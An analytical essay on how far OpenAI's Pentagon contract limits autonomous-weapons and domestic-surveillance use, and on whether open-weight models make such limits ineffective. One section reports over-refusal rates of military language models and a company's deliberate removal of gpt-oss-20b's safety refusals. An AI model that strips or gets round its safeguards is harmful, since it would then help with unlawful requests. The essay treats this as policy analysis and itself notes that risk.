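Because of the word "independently", the clause doesn't cover a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The condition about human control narrows the clause much more, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser requirement than human control. The Congressional Research Service, in a primer that Warren cites, explains that this judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than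 manual control of it.

Some examples show how little the clause may forbid:

- A model runs a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision, like the Phalanx. The directive allows this without senior review, so the clause probably does too.
- A model picks targets for Horowitz's tank-hunting munition, and senior officials have approved the weapon. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each tank, so the clause seems to allow it.
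- Nobody has approved the munition. The Pentagon is breaking its own policy, but the missing step is a review, and it is doubtful that a missing review counts as missing "human control". OpenAI would have a better argument under the first sentence of the clause, which mentions "safety and oversight protocols".
- The Pentagon has approved a missile as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the target, and a crew lets the model choose instead. Here policy does reserve the choice for a person, and the clause should forbid what the crew did.

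The clause would probably also apply to nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

So the clause mostly forbids what other rules already forbid, but it makes a violation more than an internal Pentagon matter. If a crew ignored the directive, the Pentagon would also be in breach of contract, and OpenAI would have grounds to complain or leave.

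The contract's next sentence cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and requires rigorous testing of any AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this sentence only describes the directive and creates no new duty. That may be too dismissive, since courts generally try to give every sentence of a contract some effect. But even if the sentence creates a duty, the duty is to test AI in autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if the contract excluded those weapons.

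OpenAI never relied on the clause alone, but this makes the contract one of the weaker parts of its case.

OpenAI was able to get firmer wording in the surveillance clause. The version published on February 28 barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through deliberate tracking or the use of personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had not yet formally signed the new language.

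The new surveillance wording has loopholes, such as the word "intentionally", but it forbids a specific activity, while the weapons clause depends on what other rules require. OpenAI announced no similar change to the weapons clause. Such a change might have barred the system from selecting and engaging targets without a human decision. That would have been close to what Anthropic wanted, which may be why the contract doesn't include it.

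### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

If a limit depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can change the limit by changing the policy. OpenAI says the contract addresses this by referring to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that use of its systems must stay aligned with those standards even if the rules change. When a user of X asked which words achieve this, Katrina Mulligan quoted the clause. When pressed on the phrase "applicable law", she answered that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

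The difference could soon matter, because the President has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. Suppose the new version lets software choose targets in a type of weapon for which an operator must now choose them. OpenAI's models would be allowed to do so from the day that version takes effect if the contract follows the rules as they change, but not if it is tied to the 2023 rules.

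Howard and Versweyveld argue that the contract follows the rules as they change. Their simplest argument is that lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing add a provision called a freezing clause, which would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law on that date. Freezing clauses appear mostly in international investment agreements. The published text has none, and experts they consulted could not recall one in a government purchase.

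They also cite Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring theirs, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld say the Court took this to include statutes passed later.

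The cases support OpenAI's critics less than the wording does. The 1906 law forbade what the Mottleys' contract required, whereas a looser directive would only permit what OpenAI's contract forbids, so the Pentagon could obey both by not using OpenAI's models that way. A customer's promise not to use a product for some purpose doesn't restrict Congress. And the banks in *Winstar* won because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise, even though Congress was free to change the law.

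The Pentagon could therefore have made a lasting promise, most simply by copying the rule into the contract. Unfortunately for OpenAI, the published clause doesn't do this. Its sentence about testing cites a dated version of the directive, but its sentence limiting autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date. A natural reading is that the parties knew how to specify a version and did so only for testing.

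Mulligan's account of OpenAI's intent would help if the Pentagon had shared that intent, but she spoke only for OpenAI. The legal experts Howard and Versweyveld quote were unimpressed by the published terms. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law is obeying Pentagon policy, and that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with the OpenAI researcher who called the extra wording window dressing.

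All of them were judging an excerpt of the contract, so OpenAI might have a freezing clause it hasn't published, though it would be odd to withhold one while defending the deal in public.

### Whether the cloud-only limit is a contract term

The contract excerpt in OpenAI's post doesn't mention the cloud or edge devices. The words "cloud-only deployment" appear under a separate heading, "Deployment architecture". But OpenAI also refers in the post to the "cloud deployment surface covered in our contract", which suggests that the contract at least describes a cloud service.

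SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement allows deployment only in "cloud networks". It quotes only those two words, which could come from the contract or from Altman's account of it.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon might expressly forbid edge deployment. It might instead define the service as one that runs in a data centre. The Pentagon still couldn't put the model on a drone in that case, because it would have bought access to the model and not a copy of the weights. Or OpenAI may just have chosen to deliver the service through the cloud, and could allow edge deployment later without amending the contract.

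In the first two cases, the Pentagon would need OpenAI's agreement to put the model on an edge device. In the third, it would need OpenAI's cooperation, because only OpenAI can hand over the weights. So for now the cloud-only limit is fairly safe from the Pentagon acting alone, whatever the contract says. A written ban would mainly protect against OpenAI agreeing to drop the limit, and even then the two parties could amend the ban in private. The cloud-only limit is unusual in not needing a court to enforce it, which is an advantage over the weapons clause.

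### What the released documents add

The Intercept obtained the contract documents in September 2026 through a lawsuit it brought with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that has posted them online. According to The Intercept, the original contracts commit the companies to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts include a provision on two-way information sharing.

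The Intercept reports that the companies also had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their upcoming models for the Pentagon. The contracts describe frontier labs as highly skilled at such forecasts, a claim that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls dubious. A supplier could use these exercises to warn that a model is too unreliable for a weapon, but the duty to forecast risks doesn't give it the right to stop a use, so the Pentagon could proceed despite the warning.

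The disputed clause about "minimal refusal rates" is in a document numbered P00003. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. However, The Intercept also obtained a page that both OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

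OpenAI's account can still be right, because the signed page may refer to a later text with the same number. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in Emil Michael's office, suggested something similar when he spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to such wording. The Pentagon's denial is slightly narrower, since its spokesperson said only that no active contract contains the wording. Publishing the P00003 that OpenAI did sign, with its secret parts removed, would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

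If the phrase had survived, it would have made the contract harder for the supplier to enforce. A supplier that has promised a model with minimal refusals has little basis for objecting when the customer wants fewer of them, and it could breach the contract itself by adding a safeguard that blocks more requests.

### Who could act on a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". It would first have to discover the breach, then show that some rule required human control in that case. The Pentagon wrote most of the relevant rules and would have its own interpretation of them.

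A lawsuit would probably not stop the use either. American courts very rarely order the government to carry out a contract, and a supplier that proves a breach can usually expect only money. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to OpenAI as an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most of the usual procurement rules. The remedies therefore depend heavily on the agreement's own terms, most of which aren't public.

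Nobody else is in a good position to enforce the terms. A family that lost someone to an autonomous weapon is not a party to OpenAI's contract. Other AI companies and OpenAI's own employees can't enforce it, though the employees can put pressure on their managers. An inspector general or a congressional committee could investigate, but would focus more on whether the Pentagon followed the law and its own policy than on whether it kept to its contract with OpenAI.

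OpenAI's main remedy is therefore to leave the contract. It would lose the business, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic has shown that a supplier who insists on limits may also be excluded from other defence work. A threat to leave is more believable from a supplier the Pentagon can't easily replace, but the Pentagon now has eight companies under contract for its classified networks.

### Bills in Congress

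These weaknesses are the main argument for legislation. A statute on autonomous weapons would apply regardless of which company supplied the model or where it ran. The public could read it, and the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it the way it can rewrite Directive 3000.09. Warren points out in her letter that no law now prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to put strong safeguards in the fiscal year 2027 version of the annual defence bill, which sets Pentagon policy.

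If Congress required human control of more weapons, it would also strengthen OpenAI's contract, because the weapons clause applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. In this respect, the clause is better than one tied to the law as it stood when the contract was signed.

Arms Control Today reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision's effect would depend on its exact wording. A commander who sends out a swarm with orders to destroy any tank in a valley has kept authority and responsibility in one sense, even if no person chooses the individual tanks.

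According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Congress was still working on the final text in early December, and committee provisions often change or disappear at that stage.

Senators from both parties introduced a separate oversight bill in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill could give Congress information that Warren was asking for, but the guidance wouldn't be binding.

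A statute also has limits. Congress can include waivers, as the Pentagon did in its directive, and a law that only repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would settle little. Courts are reluctant to interfere in military operations, so Congress would have to do much of the enforcement itself through hearings, mandatory reports and its control of the budget. It would still have much more power than a supplier, which can only withdraw its own product.

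### The UN talks after November 2026

An American law would not restrain Russia or China, and a military that expects to face their autonomous weapons has a reason to resist limits on its own weapons. Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

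Supporters of a treaty had hoped for a breakthrough at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, then proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on October 29.

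The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers such weapons. The members told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

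The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The experts now have a deadline for writing a text, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one. They could negotiate it outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, and no single state could then block it. But the treaty would bind only the countries that accepted it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. If the United States stayed out of this one too, it would not count as law that "requires human control" under OpenAI's contract.

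## Whether open-weight models make the restrictions ineffective

An army can download an open-weight language model and run it on its own computers without signing a contract. If open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, OpenAI's cloud-only limit may affect only which developer's model ends up in a weapon.

This substitution argument holds only if the army can adapt a free model to do the job about as well as the closed model would have. How well the adapted model performs depends heavily on the job, which might be answering questions about vehicle repair or picking out targets.

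### Why armed forces want open weights

EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up, builds language models that soldiers can run on a laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025), a paper by the company's researchers, gives resilience and secrecy as the main reasons for running models locally. An enemy can destroy a data centre or the network that leads to it, and security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. The paper also cites cost, estimating that a cloud model would cost $6,273 a year at GPT-5's prices for a user who gave it 25 multi-step tasks every working day. A local model costs almost nothing extra once the army owns the laptop.

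EdgeRunner has a product to sell, but others give similar reasons. OpenAI tells customers that open weights let them keep data on their own premises and adapt the model to their needs. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) reports that officials from OpenAI, Scale AI and US European Command were discussing military models small enough for local computers in May 2025, three months before OpenAI released its open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that by November the US military and its contractors were showing significant interest in the released models.

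Open weights also make a customer less dependent on its suppliers. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, says this is in case its operators want "an open-source made-in-China model". A command that can switch this easily loses little when a company refuses a use. But its wish for independence from suppliers doesn't imply that it wants full autonomy, and Novotny also said the command would never release a tool without a human in the loop.

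### Language models for soldiers

To make EdgeRunner 20B, the company trained the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. FitzGerald and colleagues then compared it with GPT-5, at the time one of the best closed models, on four sets of questions. Army officers had checked three of the sets, and a former Army cyber expert had written the fourth. Another language model graded the answers. With both models at their medium reasoning setting, the results were:

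| Subject | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

Across low, medium and high reasoning, EdgeRunner's model won three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 won two, and seven were ties. The company calls this parity, which is generous, because a tie means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models. On the cyber questions, the margin of error was so wide that EdgeRunner's model could have been much worse than GPT-5 or somewhat better. The company also withholds its absolute scores, so "27 percent fewer errors" could mean 3 wrong answers in 100 instead of 4, or 30 instead of 41.

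Within three months of GPT-5's release, a model that runs on a laptop came close to a frontier model on questions about military doctrine. The untuned gpt-oss-20b generated 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a MacBook Pro, compared with 155 for GPT-5 in the cloud. For this kind of work, open-weight models seem able to replace restricted ones. It is much less clear that they can do so for choosing targets, since gpt-oss-20b handles only text and can't interpret drone images.

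EdgeRunner's first model also refused many realistic military questions, which is a serious fault from a soldier's point of view. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) reports tests of 34 models on 221 questions by Army veterans, who chose realistic questions that a model was likely to refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 percent of them, and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 percent despite its military training. Among the public models, DeepSeek's R1 answered the most, 66.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 39.2 percent and GPT-5.2 only 4.2 percent.

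The company then altered EdgeRunner 20B to suppress the refusals, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 percent. Its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of about 2 percent. OpenAI's safety training still worked after ordinary retraining on military documents, but mostly stopped working once the company deliberately tried to remove it. A small company with a copy of the weights could therefore remove most refusals itself, while the Pentagon has had to argue with suppliers about them.

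FitzGerald and colleagues want to eliminate refusals in military models. Many of the refused questions were presumably legitimate, because soldiers need to understand explosives and terrorist tactics. But a model that never refuses will also help with unlawful requests unless another safeguard prevents it.

By mid-2026 EdgeRunner was working more closely with the US armed forces. Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026) says that the company's AI had gained access to classified US military data. In August the company and the Army's AI centre presented EdgeRunner-Camo, which can run on air-gapped computers. They had tuned it on records of 1.4 million conversations with an older chatbot, CamoGPT, and reported up to 37 percent fewer errors on key military tasks, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026).

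One of EdgeRunner's competitors, Legion Intelligence, showed a very small computer for local AI at a special forces trade fair, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026). The article does not specify whose models the computer runs.

All of these products are assistants that people consult, but one research prototype comes closer to controlling machines. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) used open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba to direct simulated drones and ground robots around a military checkpoint. The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and ran on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory and no graphics card. Another model checked the orders. The prototype shows that the hardware is cheap, but because the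 robots were simulated, it shows very little about how such a system would cope with a real attack.

### China's military and open models

A limit in an American contract can't restrain China's army, which can use Chinese models. Evidence from China therefore can't show that the Pentagon would find a substitute for OpenAI's models. The evidence still matters because American forces may have to fight the weapons China builds.

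Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of procurement requests made by the Chinese military since 2022. They concluded that the military is "prototyping" AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets. Such requests are good evidence of what a military wants, but they don't show that anyone delivered it or that it worked. Many of these capabilities could also come from special-purpose software without a language model.

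*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a combat-support vehicle powered by it. Simulations help people plan, tenders are requests to buy, and the unveiled vehicle may be years from service, so none of this is evidence that an open-weight language model already chooses targets on a weapon in the field.

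Mishra and colleagues also worry about terrorist groups and militias, which no longer need a large research budget to get a sophisticated model. Such a group could use a model for planning or propaganda long before it could build a weapon around one.

### What the licences allow

A developer can publish its weights and still try to keep soldiers from using them by forbidding it in the licence. The three American companies have made different choices:

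| Models | Licence | Rule on military use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and a short usage policy | None beyond obeying the law |
| Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 | Meta's own | Forbidden, with exceptions for the United States and some allies |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Google's own | None that names military use, though the terms forbid illegal and dangerous activities |
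| Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |

OpenAI's two-sentence *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b requires only that users "comply with all applicable law". That is looser than the clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which at least mentions autonomous weapons. The model's Apache 2.0 licence cannot include a ban on weapons use, because under the usual definition of open source, set out in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a licence may not discriminate against any field of use.

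Meta kept the ban on military use in Llama's terms but exempted American agencies, their contractors and certain allied governments. Mishra and colleagues oversimplify Meta's policy when they write that Google, Meta and OpenAI all began by banning military use and have since lifted the restriction.

Meta's ban also shows how little a licence can do. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had turned an early Llama model into a chatbot for military questions. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had no way to take the model back. Meta probably would not have known about the chatbot if the researchers hadn't published a paper.

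To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn of the breach, but it receives no information from a copy on an offline computer. It also has to identify who is responsible, which is hard because anyone can get the weights from someone else who downloaded them. If a foreign army is responsible, the developer would have to sue a state that is usually immune from such suits abroad. An American developer that sued its own government could at best win money, because US law doesn't let a copyright owner get a court order to stop the government's use. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

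A licence can still influence companies that worry about legal risk and their reputation. An American defence contractor would hesitate to build a product on a model whose terms forbid it, which is presumably why Meta announced its exceptions. But a military ban therefore mostly keeps out the users who are most likely to obey other rules as well.

### OpenAI's two policies

Despite OpenAI's limit on edge deployment, a weapons maker can install gpt-oss-20b on any computer with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI writes in its model card that once the weights are public, determined attackers could train away the refusals, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor "revoke access". It gives much the same reasons for keeping its other models in the cloud. OpenAI's open-weight models were also reportedly part of bids for the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest.

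One defence of the restrictions is that OpenAI's open models are much weaker than the models it now sells. They were roughly level with its smaller reasoning models of 2025. OpenAI also concluded that releasing them would not give people dangerous new abilities in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close to matching them.

This is the substitution argument again, and OpenAI uses it in favour of publishing. A developer can consistently publish what others can already get and hold back what they can't, which would include OpenAI's frontier models as long as they stay ahead. But if that is OpenAI's rule, it stops justifying the edge limit for each model once an open model catches up. GPT-5.4 nano scores about the same as an open model that fits on a gaming card, so the rule would give no reason to keep nano off a vehicle. OpenAI has never stated such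 a rule, and the February post excludes edge devices without mentioning how capable the model is.

OpenAI's pre-release safety tests did not measure how well the models could direct a drone or rank targets. OpenAI may have been right that a text-only model added little danger of this kind, but it has not published evidence for that.

Another defence is about responsibility. If OpenAI put a model on the Pentagon's drones, its engineers would be helping to build the weapon, and the company would be paid for it. A company that publishes weights is further removed from what any one user does with them. Many people would accept this distinction, although it has no bearing on how many autonomous weapons there will be. OpenAI also has less control over a downloaded model than it would over an edge device it supplied under contract.

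### How far ahead the closed models are

This argument depends on how much capability an army loses by using an open model. Raschka measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

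The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. So the Pentagon would be about three months behind if it were willing to use a Chinese model and about six if it weren't. Raschka notes that developers may have stronger unreleased models, but those make no difference to a customer who can't buy them.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the skill. Mozilla estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on hacking, a skill Cyber Command would care about. None of these figures measures target recognition, and models small enough to run on a drone are further behind.

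It is hard to tell whether closed models will stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could widen their lead by training directly on feedback from their many users. An offline military model returns no feedback to its developer, but an army can collect its own, as the records behind EdgeRunner-Camo show. By Mozilla's figures, however, open models are improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though trends this short often don't last.

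### What a delay is worth

Even a six-month lag can be useful, because it applies to each new ability. It gives testers time to study a model before anyone installs a similar one on a weapon, and gives other armies time to prepare defences. But the lag is short compared with the time international negotiations take. The UN's experts have until 2028 to finish a draft on autonomous weapons, and any open model that matches today's frontier will be old by then.

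A delay can also do harm. An army determined to field an autonomous weapon this year may use an older open model if it can't get the best closed one. The limit works if the army waits, but if it goes ahead, the weapon will probably make more mistakes, and some of the people it kills might have lived had the developer agreed to help. This possibility ought to trouble Anthropic, which objects on grounds of reliability, more than it troubles a developer that opposes autonomous weapons of any quality. The best answer is that commanders may be less willing to trust a weaker model with the decision, which is plausible but untested.

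If the limit means that American forces and their enemies both have to rely on open models at the front, the United States also gives up some of the advantage of having the leading AI companies. People who think American autonomous weapons deter wars will consider this a serious loss.

### Refusing when others will not

A developer may decline to help build a weapon even if its refusal changes nothing. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast object detector that anyone could download. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped this research, citing military uses and threats to privacy. Other researchers published the next version about two months later. His decision quickly failed as a way to keep object detectors out of weapons, but he could still choose not to spend his career on them, whatever others did.

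Companies can reason the same way, and their employees often want them to. But a company that refuses on these grounds needs separate evidence to claim that its refusal makes autonomous weapons less likely.

A refusal might make other suppliers more or less willing to set limits. If several leading developers refuse, an army may have to accept limits or make do with less. But if only one refuses and a rival replaces it the same day, the others learn that setting limits loses them business. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher quoted by Hiebert, warns that large contracts for the first company to cross an ethical line start "a race to the bottom". Hiebert adds that the Anthropic dispute boosted start-ups trying to put AI models directly into weapons.

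### Evidence that a limit made a difference

The most direct evidence that the restrictions work would be records showing that a weapons team wanted a closed model on board, could not get one, and then stopped, slowed down or accepted a worse weapon. If the records instead showed that the team downloaded an open model and met its targets on schedule, the restrictions would have achieved nothing in that case.

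Researchers could also test the best closed and open models on the same military task, such as telling attackers from birds in a simulated drone defence. If the models had similar error rates, withholding the closed one would make little difference for that task, even if their scores on general tests differed widely.

The timing of adoption would also help show whether restrictions matter. If military developers began putting language models on drones within weeks of an open model reaching a certain level of ability, the lack of such a model had probably been holding them back. If nothing changed for a year, the obstacle was more likely hardware, testing or a lack of interest, in which case a supplier's restrictions would have made little difference.

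There is little public evidence so far. The clearest example is Lilt, a translation company with military customers. It used Llama, Gemma or its own models because closed models that worked only online were unsuitable for secure, offline systems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*. This is consistent with the argument that users can replace restricted models with open-weight ones, but it is much easier to find a suitable model for translating documents than for choosing targets.
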